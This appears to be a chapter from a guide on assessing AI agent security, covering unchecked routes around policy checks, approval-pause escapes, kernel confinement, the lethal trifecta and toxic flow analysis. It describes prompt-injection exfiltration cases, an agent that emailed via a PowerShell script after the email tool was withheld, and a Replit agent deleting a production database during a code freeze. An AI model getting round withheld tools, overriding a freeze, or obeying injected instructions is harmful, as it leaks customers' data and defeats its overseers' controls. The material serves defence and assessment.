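Rule 4 of the retailer's policy lets the support assistant send email only to the address on the customer's record. The rule names a real tool and the engine enforces it, but the assistant could still email a stranger through `run_script`, which can start any mail program on the server. The enforcement point receives the call that starts the script but not the email itself, so rule 4 is never applied to the email. Such emails belong to E \ M, the actions that no enforcement point checks, and the table that matches rules to tools has no row for them.

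An agent can also bypass the policy check through a browser where the user is already signed in, or with a stored credential that its code can read. *Your Agent Has a Side Door* (Greenberg, 2026) retells a case that Michael Forrester of the consultancy Accenture described at a developers' conference in Toronto. An employee wanted an agent to send an email, but the company hadn't given the agent an email tool. The agent wrote a script in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, and sent the message through Outlook with the employee's access. Forrester didn't consider this a security violation, because the agent used only what an approved machine already offered.

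According to the account, the agent could send email even though the company had withheld the email tool. The account is second-hand, and the company and agent are unnamed, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

### Starting from the outcome

Greenberg recommends choosing an action that matters and listing every way the agent could bring it about, instead of starting from the tool list. As a procedure:

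1. Choose an outcome and describe it as a result, without naming a tool. "An email reaches an address that isn't on the customer's record" works. "The agent calls `send_email`" doesn't, because it rules out every other route from the start.
2. List the routes. For email, Greenberg lists the MCP tool, a shell that can use a local mail program, a browser signed in to webmail, and any token in the agent's environment that permits sending mail. The inventory may add other agents, and tools that cause an email as a side effect.
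3. For each route, write down whose identity the receiving service gets, because the service decides what to allow on that basis. The MCP tool may have an account with narrow permissions, while the shell and the browser act as the user, with everything the user may do.
4. Mark whether anything checks the outcome before it happens. A check on an earlier step counts only if it can tell this outcome from a harmless one.

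The existing rules are a good source of outcomes, because somebody set each limit to prevent a particular result. The retailer's rules suggest three: a refund of 500 or more, an email to a stranger and an erased customer record.

Suppose the assistant has its own mailbox. The server that runs its scripts also has a mail program signed in to the support team's mailbox, and an environment variable on that server holds a key for the company's newsletter service. The policy still defaults to allow.

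| Route to an email | Identity the mail service gets | Does anything check the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | The assistant's mailbox | Yes, rule 4 |
| `run_script` with the server's mail program | The support team's mailbox | No |
| `run_script` with the newsletter key | The company's newsletter account | No |
| `fetch_url`, through a website that sends mail on request | The website's operator | No |
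| `issue_refund`, if the payment provider emails a receipt | The payment provider | No, rule 3 checks only the amount |

Greenberg's browser route is missing because the assistant has no browser tool, although a script might be able to start a browser on the server.

Four of the five routes have no check on the recipient, but some are riskier than others. A receipt has fixed text and probably goes to the customer who got the refund. An email from an unrelated website won't look as if the retailer wrote it, but it could still leak customer data. The newsletter key is more serious because it may let a script email thousands of people in the company's name. The identity column also shows where to look for evidence afterwards. If a script used the newsletter key, the assistant's own log would contain only a call to `run_script`, but the newsletter service would have a record of each message.

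Denying by default would close three of the four unchecked routes. If the team later adds a rule that allows `run_script` because a weekly report depends on it, both script routes will reopen, and the new rule won't mention email.

### Measuring what an agent can reach

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies an outcome-first approach to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. It defines 599 outcomes in 46 categories, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. The largest groups concern files (146 outcomes), execution environments (107) and software development (99).

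Each outcome has a contract that defines the starting conditions and what counts as success, whichever tool the agent uses. To deploy an application, for example, the agent has to change the running application, not just its source code. To replace a credential, it has to activate the new one and retire the old one.

#### Coalitions and two measures

Chen and colleagues also worked out who has to take part for an outcome to occur. A participant may be the model that does the work, the user who approves requests, or a second model that reviews them. A group of participants is sufficient for an outcome if the system lets them bring it about without anyone else. A sufficient group is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any one member makes it insufficient.

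The paper illustrates this with a bank. A case handler who can pay clients directly is a minimal coalition of one. If the bank requires a reviewer to approve each payment, the minimal coalition is the case handler and the reviewer. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition can achieve the outcome.

Let X be the full list of outcomes and X_C the outcomes for which configuration C has at least one minimal sufficient coalition. For each outcome x in X_C, let m(x) be the size of the smallest one. The two main measures are then:

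System Authority: v = |X_C| / |X|

Authority Separation: m̄ = (sum of m(x) over all x in X_C) / |X_C|

System Authority (v) is the share of outcomes within reach, and Authority Separation (m̄) is the average number of participants those outcomes require. In Codex's Ask mode, the agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval, and 2 are out of reach. So v = 597 / 599 ≈ 0.997 and m̄ = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.467.

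Because m(x) is a minimum over every route, a single unreviewed route lowers it to one, however many reviewed routes lead to the same result. This makes the measure useful for finding checks that an agent doesn't need to pass.

#### Results for 13 configurations

To find the coalitions, Chen and colleagues read the source code of fixed versions of the products and ran controlled tests with synthetic data. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so System Authority shows what could happen if every reviewer agreed. The "Agent alone" column shows what could happen without any reviewer's approval.

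| Configuration | Agent alone | Two participants | Three participants | Out of reach | v | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
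| Gemini Default + Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit + Model Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo + Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan + Model Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

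OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing ordinary files with the built-in editing tool. Yet the agent can reach the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in Build, the mode for doing the work, and it doesn't need the user's approval for any of them in either mode. The agent still has the shell in Plan mode, and it can also hand work to helper agents that have one. Someone who read only the editing restriction might reasonably conclude that the agent can't change files in Plan mode.

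Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell tool, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. The other Plan mode has the same purpose but does not close most of the routes.

In Codex, the agent can reach 599 outcomes in Full Access, compared with 597 in Ask and Auto. The two extra outcomes are changing a password and activating a group membership. The larger difference is that 279 outcomes no longer need approval from a reviewer, who is the user in Ask and a second model in Auto.

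Gemini's Model Review, by contrast, requires a second model's agreement for nearly every outcome, though it closes no routes. The 11 exceptions are outcomes that finish before the review takes place.

A tool that runs arbitrary commands accounts for much of the reach in all three products because it gives access to databases, network programs and deployment systems. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to the size of E. The retailer's assistant has seven tools, but `run_script` alone may produce more outcomes than the other six together.

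#### Helper agents

Adding an agent can add a route or add a check. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues score each participant by averaging 1/d over the 599 outcomes, where d is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes the participant. An outcome with no such coalition counts as zero. In Codex's Ask mode, the main agent scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 ≈ 0.764.

Each helper that the main agent starts also scores 0.764, and the main agent's score stays the same, so the helpers can do everything the main agent can without any extra agreement. The paper calls this replication. Requiring a reviewer's agreement lowers the main agent's score. For example, it falls from 0.916 to 0.468 when Model Review is added to Gemini's Yolo mode. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant to look through code, but it can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself.

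#### What the numbers leave open

Chen and colleagues also found that some command checks in Codex and OpenCode could fail to recognise an equivalent command. This had less effect where a sandbox still limited what the command could reach. They reported the findings privately to both developers.

If the analysis omits a route, the true System Authority is higher than the table shows, and an outcome may need fewer participants. The results apply only to the versions tested, which for Codex date from August 2026. All outcomes have equal weight, so the drop from 552 to 76 doesn't measure how much harm Gemini's Plan mode prevents. A reviewer counts as a full participant even if it approves everything, and according to the paper, people accept most permission prompts.

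An assessor can use the method with ten or twenty outcomes from the organisation's own rules, rather than 599. For each restriction, the assessor works out which outcomes the agent can reach, and who has to agree to them, with and without the restriction. If it changes neither, the agent has another route around it.

### A developer's count of its own coverage

Developers often report how much of their own system a policy check covers. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Son put it in the kernel because a check that runs as a library inside the agent's process has the same privileges as the agent's code, so it can't serve as a security boundary.

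The first version of the paper claimed that there were 123 paths from the agent to the system and that all of them were checked. The July 2026 revision withdraws that claim. Son rebuilt the program that lists the paths, and it found 59.

| Kind of path | Total | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 that only read descriptive information |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | None |
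| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 that only read descriptive information, 5 that touch no protected resource, 6 that reach resources |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 16 |

The six system calls that reach resources appear, from their names, to store and fetch data and to send and receive messages. Son plans to add checks for them in a later version.

The same count supports several claims about coverage. Counting all the paths gives 43 out of 59, or 73%. Leaving out the ten that Son considers harmless gives 43 out of 49, or 88%. If the developer counts only the functions and MCP tools, every path that can change anything passes a check, so the developer could advertise complete coverage. An outsider can't tell which paths a percentage includes without a list of them.

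An assessor should therefore ask for that list, including the paths the developer left out and the reasons, and check those reasons. Son's read-only paths return things like the catalogue of tools, which is probably harmless, but a developer who used the same label for `lookup_customer` would be excusing access to every customer's record. Son's list also covers only direct calls, and the argument assumes that the sandbox and kernel have no flaws. No outsider has repeated the count, although the published breakdown makes that easier.

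Coverage also doesn't measure whether the check decides correctly. Son wrote and labelled 101 tool calls, 37 dangerous and 64 harmless. The gateway allowed 7 of the dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the harmless ones. The 7 dangerous calls it allowed weren't in E \ M, because they passed through the check, but they were still within the agent's effective reach.

### When an approval pause holds only one action

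An action can escape the check by running while another action awaits approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks for building agents. Five of them, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back only the branch that had requested approval. Any other action the agent had started in the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding.

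Suppose the retailer's finance team has to approve large refunds, and the assistant proposes a refund and a confirmation email in the same step. The email may go out before anyone has approved the refund, and the team can't recall it if they then reject the refund.

To see how regular this was, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause ran during it. None of the 363 actions after the approval on the same branch ran during the pause, nor did any of the 331 actions in later steps on parallel branches. The framework's scheduling causes this behaviour, so approving or rejecting faster wouldn't help.

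How often this problem occurs depends on the model and the task. Khan tested four models on three tasks chosen because they tend to cause it, and an action escaped the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o and zero for a DeepSeek model. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which Khan didn't write, the two models tested mostly made their changes one at a time, so the problem could seldom occur. However, 45 of that benchmark's 115 retail tasks require at least two changes to data, and newer models may combine them more often.

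Khan doesn't call the behaviour a bug. The frameworks' documentation implies that a pause stops the whole run but doesn't formally guarantee it. An assessor who has marked an action "needs approval" should check whether the pause also stops the other actions in the same step.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program outside the framework. Each tool must request permission from SoundGate just before it acts, and SoundGate holds the request until a person decides. With SoundGate, no action bypassed the check in any of the 1,200 runs. This guarantee holds only if every tool requests permission, which the next two remedies, removing routes and confining processes, help to ensure.

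### Removing the route

The most reliable way to close a route is to remove the tool, credential or signed-in session it depends on. The actions that needed it are then no longer in E, so no rule has to cover them. Deleting the newsletter key from the retailer's server would close one of the four unchecked email routes, and it would not affect the assistant's work if its scripts never send newsletters.

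Removing `run_script` would close two routes, but it would also prevent the scripts' legitimate uses. That loss can be large. Most of the 476 outcomes given up in Gemini's Plan mode are things a developer might want from a coding agent. The retailer could instead replace the script tool with a narrower one, such as `create_weekly_report`, whose arguments the enforcement point can check. Building such a tool takes development time, and each new task needs another one.

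Removal works only if it covers every route to the outcome, which OpenCode's Plan mode fails to do by leaving the shell.

### Confining the process

If a general-purpose tool has to stay, the operating system can limit what its process reaches. Khan compares six layers that push a tool's actions towards SoundGate. The first two depend on developers, and the other four are Linux features that the kernel enforces.

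| Layer | What it covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool, which asks the gate first | Every tool that has a wrapper | Misses any tool that a developer forgot to wrap |
| A linter, which scans the code for missing wrappers | Direct calls to functions on a list | Misses calls that the program puts together as it runs, and code inside other people's libraries |
| A network namespace, which gives the process its own isolated network | All network traffic from the process | Misses files, shared memory and messages to other programs on the machine |
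| An eBPF filter, a small program inside the kernel | Network connections and messages to any address except the gate's | Misses the same things as the namespace |
| A seccomp filter, which blocks chosen system calls | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | Also blocks file writes that the tool needs |
| Landlock, which restricts access to files by folder | File writes outside the tool's working folder | Didn't restrict reading in Khan's set-up |

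The network layers miss routes like the one in Forrester's story. The script had Outlook send the message, so a filter on the script's own network connections might have had nothing to block.

If wrappers are the only layer and a developer forgets one, the tool acts without permission and nobody notices. With a network layer underneath, the kernel blocks the tool's first outside connection and the developer gets an error message.

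Khan reran the tests for the five Python frameworks inside isolated networks. SoundGate still worked, and the kernel blocked a tool without a wrapper from connecting to the outside. In a separate test, a tool without a wrapper tried to write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the seccomp filter and failed with it. Khan recommends the eBPF filter where the kernel supports it, then the isolated network, and wrappers and the linter on their own only where neither is available.

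In Khan's tests, SoundGate added about a millisecond to each change an agent made, which few users would notice. Its larger drawbacks are operational. If SoundGate is down, every action that needs its permission stops, which Khan considers the right choice for irreversible actions. A tool that can reach only the gate's address can't contact the mail server even after an approval, so something on the gate's side has to forward the approved request. Most real agents need further exceptions, for example to reach a model that runs on another company's servers, and each exception is a new route that belongs on the outcome's list.

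A more elaborate check takes longer. In Son's gateway, the fixed rules and the log entry take about 11 microseconds per call, but a safety judgement by a language model takes between 332 and 556 milliseconds, depending on the model. The gateway makes these judgements one at a time, so it can handle fewer than three calls a second with its default model.

### Checking at the resource

Greenberg recommends having the mail service refuse forbidden messages, because every email route ends there. A gateway in front of the agent's MCP tools can't stop messages that never pass through it. A check at the mail service moves actions from E \ M into M even if nobody has identified every route.

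Google is introducing checks of this kind for Workspace, its office suite, which includes Gmail and Drive. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), agents will have to connect through Google's MCP servers or its command-line program from 1 February 2027. Both prompt the user to confirm sensitive operations, such as sending an email, changing who can open a file or editing many items at once. The MCP servers also check each request against the organisation's permissions and data-leak rules. Third-party agents have to identify themselves with their own client ID, so that administrators can distinguish them from ordinary applications.

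In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, Google says it made the change because the older programming interfaces were for apps "where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". OAuth is a standard that lets users grant an application limited access to an account. An agent with a valid token may act on instructions from a hostile email, in which case the token is not evidence of what the user wants.

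The older interfaces stay open for conventional applications. Gerke reports in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, on a German technology site, that agents that keep using them directly will be limited to the free tier's quotas, whatever the customer pays. On the new route, through the MCP servers, the free tier allows 5,000 requests a day for each project and service. From April 2027, the larger tier will charge for Gmail, Calendar and Drive from the first request. Google says more than 99% of active developers are currently within the free quotas.

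A check at the service also depends on correctly identifying who made the request. An agent that works through an employee's signed-in browser acts under the employee's identity, and neither the separate client ID nor the confirmation on Google's MCP servers would apply to it. The company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account on a machine where no employee is signed in.

The retailer could do the same by signing the support team's mail program out of the server. With the newsletter key also removed, a script could send only from the assistant's own mailbox. The mail service could then reject any message from that mailbox to someone who isn't a customer, whether it came from `send_email` or a script. The service couldn't check whether the recipient is the customer the conversation is about, so a script could still send one customer's details to another, and rule 4 would still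 be necessary for `send_email`.

Refunds are easier to limit at the service. If the payment provider lets the retailer set a daily refund limit for its key, that limit would apply to `issue_refund` and to any script that has read the key. It would also count refunds across all the assistant's sessions, which the caps in AgentCore can't do.

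## Permitted steps that together do harm

Suppose a stranger's email asks the retailer's support assistant to look up another customer and then open a web page whose address includes that customer's phone number. Rule 1 allows `read_inbox`, rule 2 allows `lookup_customer` for any customer, and the default allows `fetch_url`. If the model follows the instructions, every call passes the policy check, and the website's owner finds the phone number in the site's log.

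The enforcement point allows or blocks each call based on its tool and arguments. The last call contains a web address, but no record of where the parts of that address came from or who asked for it. Forbidding any one of the three calls outright would also stop legitimate work, so the assessor has to examine sequences of calls.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that lets an attacker steal data in this way. The agent has:

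- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The theft needs all three, so removing any one prevents it. External communication includes more than tools for sending messages. Any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. A single server can supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private repositories as well as public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Users can also combine servers whose developers didn't plan for them to be used together.

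Some routes by which data can leave are hard to recognise. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain external images, and opening such a message sent requests to outside websites with data in the URLs. The retailer's rule 4 may have the same weakness, because it checks an email's recipient but not its contents. Restricting `send_email` to plain text would stop the images.

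The trifecta describes theft, but destruction requires only untrusted content and a destructive tool, such as `purge_customer`. Sometimes an agent destroys data without any attacker. Help Net Security mentions a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze. An assessor should therefore also search for shorter sequences that end in a deletion or a payment.

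### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of Snyk, published toxic flow analysis, a method for finding these sequences. A conventional program follows paths that its developers wrote, whereas an agent may combine its tools in any way. The retailer's seven tools have 128 possible subsets, and 20 tools would have more than a million, even ignoring the order of the calls. A flow graph is much smaller because each edge runs from one tool to another, so seven tools have at most 42 edges and 20 tools have at most 380.

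Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two stages, building the graph and then finding and scoring the dangerous flows. For an assessor working by hand, they come to four steps:

1. Label each tool. Note whether outsiders can write what it returns, whether it returns private data, and whether it can send data out or destroy something.
2. Draw an edge from one tool to another wherever the output of the first could end up in the arguments of the second.
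3. Search for paths that start at an untrusted source, pass through private data and end at a way out. *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem*, a guide from Snyk, writes this pattern as "untrusted → sensitive → public".
4. Score the paths so that people can deal with the worst ones first.

Two calls joined by an edge need not be consecutive. Earlier results stay in the model's context, so a customer's record can appear in the arguments of a call ten steps later.

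The analysis can use tool definitions alone or add records of what agents do in production. Those records are good evidence that a path is real, but a path missing from them may still be unsafe, because an attacker could trigger a sequence that has never occurred.

Invariant Labs included a preview of the analysis in its scanner, MCP-scan. The announcement illustrates the method with the GitHub attack but gives no figures on how many of the scanner's warnings are correct.

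### The flow graph of the example agent

Three of the retailer's tools are enough for a small graph. We assume for now that `read_inbox` returns only the message the assistant is answering.

| Tool | Untrusted content? | Private data? | Way out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Yes, from anyone with an email address | No, only what the sender wrote | No |
| `lookup_customer` | Partly, because customers can edit some fields | Yes | No |
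| `fetch_url` | Yes, from anyone with a website | No | Yes, in the address it requests |

No data flows into `read_inbox`, which leaves four edges.

| Edge | What can pass along it | Does the work require it? |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` → `lookup_customer` | A name or order number | Yes, for almost every reply |
| `read_inbox` → `fetch_url` | A link from the message | Rarely |
| `fetch_url` → `lookup_customer` | A name from a web page | No |
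| `lookup_customer` → `fetch_url` | Anything in the record | Only for tracking parcels |

Step 3 finds three dangerous paths:

- `read_inbox` → `lookup_customer` → `fetch_url`, if the hostile instruction is in an email
- `fetch_url` → `lookup_customer` → `fetch_url`, if it is on a web page
- `lookup_customer` → `fetch_url`, if it is in a field that a customer has edited

All three paths end with the edge from `lookup_customer` to `fetch_url`, so that is the one to cut. Cutting the edge from `read_inbox` to `lookup_customer` would close only the first path, and the assistant could no longer look up the customer who wrote to it. Willison likewise argues that the route for sending data out is usually the easiest part of an agent to restrict without making it much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing requests. OpenAI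 says hostile text can still distort an answer in this mode, and its security chief described the mode as a trade-off for people at elevated risk.

To cut the edge, the enforcement point has to refuse `fetch_url` for the rest of a session once `lookup_customer` has returned a record. Dogwood, the AgentCore policy language whose conditions can refer to earlier events, should be able to express this rule. A new session would allow `fetch_url` again, but it would also start without the record in its context, unless the assistant's memory carries data between sessions.

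The rule would also block parcel tracking, since the tracking number comes from the customer's record. The retailer could replace `fetch_url` with a narrower tool, such as `track_parcel`, that accepts a tracking number and builds the courier's web address itself, so the model can't control where the request goes.

Keeping `fetch_url` and allowing only the courier's domain would be simpler but weaker. Willison's collection contains two attacks that went through permitted domains. Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, could contact Anthropic's API, so researchers had it upload files there using an attacker's account. In ForcedLeak, the attack through a Salesforce customer record, researchers registered a lapsed domain that Salesforce still trusted and had the data sent there.

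The cut also depends on the labels. If `read_inbox` returns the whole inbox, the result includes other customers' messages, which can flow straight to `fetch_url`. If `run_script` can reach the network without a check, a script can open the same website.

### Attack graphs for operating systems

Security researchers searched for chains of permitted steps long before AI agents existed. In *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems* (2009), Chen, Li and Mao looked for them in SELinux and AppArmor, two Linux systems that restrict what each program may do. Their tool, VulSAN, converts the security policy, the ordinary file permissions and the list of running services into logical facts, from which it builds a host attack graph.

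Each node in the graph is a position the attacker might hold, defined by the user account, group and policy label of a process under the attacker's control. An edge means that taking over a particular program would move the attacker from one position to another. VulSAN then lists the minimal attack paths. A path is minimal if no other path reaches the goal by taking over only some of the same programs.

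The table shows the number of minimal paths by which a remote attacker could install a rootkit, which is malicious code inside the kernel.

| System | Paths through one program | Paths through two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 8.04 with AppArmor | 3 | 34 |
| Ubuntu 8.04 with SELinux | 6 | 97 |
| Fedora 8 with SELinux | 1 | 13 |

Without either system, Ubuntu had seven paths that each went through a single program, so its SELinux policy lengthened only one of them. Fedora also used SELinux, but with a much tighter policy. Comparing the totals assumes that all programs are equally hard to take over, which the paper acknowledges is questionable.

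VulSAN's graph was accurate only when it covered every layer of protection. When the analysis included the SELinux policy but left out ordinary user permissions, it reported five additional one-program paths that didn't exist. An agent's flow graph can also show paths that don't exist if the assessor leaves out a limit that the mail service or the database imposes.

To follow an edge in VulSAN's graph, an attacker needs a flaw in a program, but in an agent's flow graph the attacker only needs the model to follow an instruction.

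*Integrity Walls* (Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger, 2012) addresses what corresponds to the labelling step. Developers often fail to protect all the places where a program reads something an attacker controls, because they don't know where those places are. To find them, the method uses the access-control policy to identify each program's adversaries, and a mechanism in the Linux kernel records which of the program's entry points use resources those adversaries control. The team ran it on all the programs in Ubuntu 10.04 Desktop and discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in a start-up script that had been available since 2006 and in the then recently released Icecat web browser.

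An assessor can label an agent's inputs similarly, by checking which accounts have permission to write to each field of the customer database.

### Experiments on agents

#### Sending more than the user asked for

An agent can also expose data without an attacker. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies "data over-exposure", in which an agent passes on more data than its task requires. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The tool that reads the file returns the whole transaction record, and the agent emails the auditor the card number and security code as well.

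They define the over-exposed data as:

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the first tool returned, and D_trans is what the agent sent out. D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is what the receiving tool needs for the task. The over-exposed data is whatever the agent retrieved and sent that the user didn't mean to send and the receiving tool didn't need.

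AgentRaft builds a graph of the agent's functions. It first keeps pairs of functions whose output and input types are compatible, then asks a language model whether one function's output would make sense as the other's input. The model check matters because a text field accepts almost any text. In the largest agent tested, 36 functions could form 1,260 ordered pairs, but only 111 were real links. Across all four agents, AgentRaft found 301 of 321 real links and reported 11 that didn't exist.

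The system then writes a request designed to lead the agent along each path, runs it, and records which data reaches the end. Three language models vote on whether each field was necessary. Lin and colleagues tested this on four agents they had built, with 121 functions in total. They labelled 60 of these functions by hand as sources of user data and 24 as ways for data to leave. They took the tools from a crawl of 6,675 on an MCP marketplace, but the results apply only to these four agents, all of which ran on GPT-5.1.

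| What they counted | Total | With over-exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Paths from a source to a way out | 608 | 347 (57.1%) |
| Requests, about five for each path | 3,035 | 1,158 (38.2%) |

The share of paths is higher because a path counted if even one of its five requests over-exposed data. Both figures show that many paths in the graph can over-expose data in practice. They don't measure how often an agent leaks data in ordinary use, because AgentRaft wrote the requests to exercise particular paths. In a manual check of 400 requests, 97.5% of the fields the models had flagged were indeed over-exposed.

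This gives the retailer a reason to check how much `lookup_customer` returns. If a reply needs only the delivery date, a tool that returns only that date can't cause the assistant to quote an internal note about the customer. Lin and colleagues recommend splitting broad tools in this way.

#### Rules about combinations

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests whether a policy check can block harmful combinations of steps if its rules mention them. The system describes each tool with facts such as "can access the network" and "reads environment variables". Its rules are written in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a solver works out what follows from the facts and rules. A rule can depend on earlier steps, for example by denying network access after the agent has read sensitive data.

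In one case, an agent queries a database and then tries to update a project on GitHub. Both tools are harmless and each call suits its task, but ToolGuardian blocks the update because it would send database records to an outside service.

The experiment used 16 tools, half of them malicious variants of real ones, and 20 scenarios. In 12 scenarios the agent took a single step, and in 8 it took several. Ravindran and Deochake also wrote the same policy as ordinary Python code and as instructions to a language model. All three versions decided all 20 scenarios correctly. They then removed the rules about combinations from the Python version:

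| Python version | Single-step scenarios correct | Multi-step scenarios correct |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Without the rules about combinations | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |

All four errors allowed something the check should have blocked. An assessor who tested only single calls would have found no difference between the two versions.

The perfect scores are weak evidence of how ToolGuardian would perform elsewhere, because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together. The comparison between the two rows is more informative, since only the rules changed. It also suggests that having rules about combinations matters more than which logic language they are written in.

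### How common the combinations are

Two security companies have counted risky combinations in published MCP servers. Both sell products that address the problem.

Noma analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that Noma found high-risk capabilities in 76% of the MCP servers that organisations use. Help Net Security reports that half of the servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted content and have access to sensitive data, which completes the trifecta.

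Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) covers 500 published servers, and SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* gives the full breakdown.

| Capability | Share of 500 servers |
|---|---|
| Reads and writes local files | 82% |
| Makes outgoing network calls | 73% |
| Runs shell commands | 50% |
| Files and network | 62% |
| Files, network and shell commands | 40% |

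Reco didn't count whether a server takes in untrusted content, so the last combination, which it calls the full set, isn't the lethal trifecta. The 62% of servers with both file access and network access is also only slightly above the roughly 60% (0.82 × 0.73) expected if the two were unrelated, because each is so common.

Both companies counted combinations within one server. An agent usually connects to several, and one server's file access can combine with another's network access, so the share of agents with a risky combination is probably higher than these figures. The figures don't measure how many of those combinations an attacker could use. For example, a server that can read only its own settings folder still counts as having file access.

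### Too many paths

If most servers can read files and reach the network, a flow graph will contain dangerous paths for almost any useful agent. A report that lists hundreds of these paths does little to help whoever has to fix them. The output's usefulness depends on the labels and scores.

The retailer's seven tools show how much the labels matter. One assessor might label them from their one-line descriptions. Another might assume the worst about each tool, after a test has shown that `fetch_url` can't reach the company's internal pages.

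| Label | From the descriptions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | `read_inbox`, `fetch_url` | `read_inbox`, `fetch_url`, `lookup_customer`, `run_script` |
| Private data | `lookup_customer` | `read_inbox`, `lookup_customer`, `run_script` |
| Way out | `send_email` | `send_email`, `fetch_url`, `issue_refund`, `run_script` |
| Combinations of the three | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 |

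(`issue_refund` is a way out in the worst case because the payment provider may email a receipt. One tool can fill several roles in the same combination.)

The short list omits the theft through `fetch_url` because "retrieves a web page" doesn't sound like a way to send anything. The long list includes it along with 47 other entries, many of them variations on the same problem.

Following VulSAN's idea of minimal paths, the assessor can drop every combination that contains a smaller complete one. Seven remain: `run_script` alone, and either `read_inbox` or `lookup_customer` paired with each of `fetch_url`, `send_email` and `issue_refund`. The assessor should repeat this after every fix. For example, limiting `read_inbox` to returning one message and `lookup_customer` to returning fields that only staff write would remove both pairs ending in `send_email` but add a path through all three tools.

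#### Scoring the paths

Invariant Labs and Snyk Labs announced the method without explaining how they calculate their scores, so assessors need their own scale. A simple option is to grade each of the trifecta's three parts from 0 to 2 and multiply the grades. The score is then zero if any part is missing, which is appropriate because a theft needs all three.

| Path | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out | Score |
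|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` → `lookup_customer` → `fetch_url` | 2, anyone can write | 2, any record | 2, any website | 8 |
| `read_inbox` → `lookup_customer` → `send_email` | 2, anyone can write | 2, any record | 1, only to customers | 4 |
| `fetch_url` → `lookup_customer` → `send_email` | 1, only if the assistant opens the page | 2, any record | 1, only to customers | 2 |
| `read_inbox` → `lookup_customer` → `issue_refund` | 2, anyone can write | 2, any record | 0, the receipt has fixed text | 0 |

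These grades are judgements, and a wrong zero is especially dangerous. Someone who believed that `fetch_url` only receives data would score the worst path 0. It is safer to give a zero only after testing the tool.

More evidence about tools doesn't always improve decisions either. ToolGuardian's logic rules for admitting tools were right for 88% of the 16 tools when they used descriptions, system calls and observed behaviour. Adding source code analysis reduced this to 81%. The code showed that some harmless tools had powerful abilities, and the rules rejected two of them.

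It is also hard to estimate how likely the model is to follow a hostile instruction. In 2025 Willison wrote that an attacker could easily trick any agent with all three parts. Newer models resist these attacks much better. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios using the versions of Claude Code available in July 2026. None succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's setup instructions include running a malicious package.

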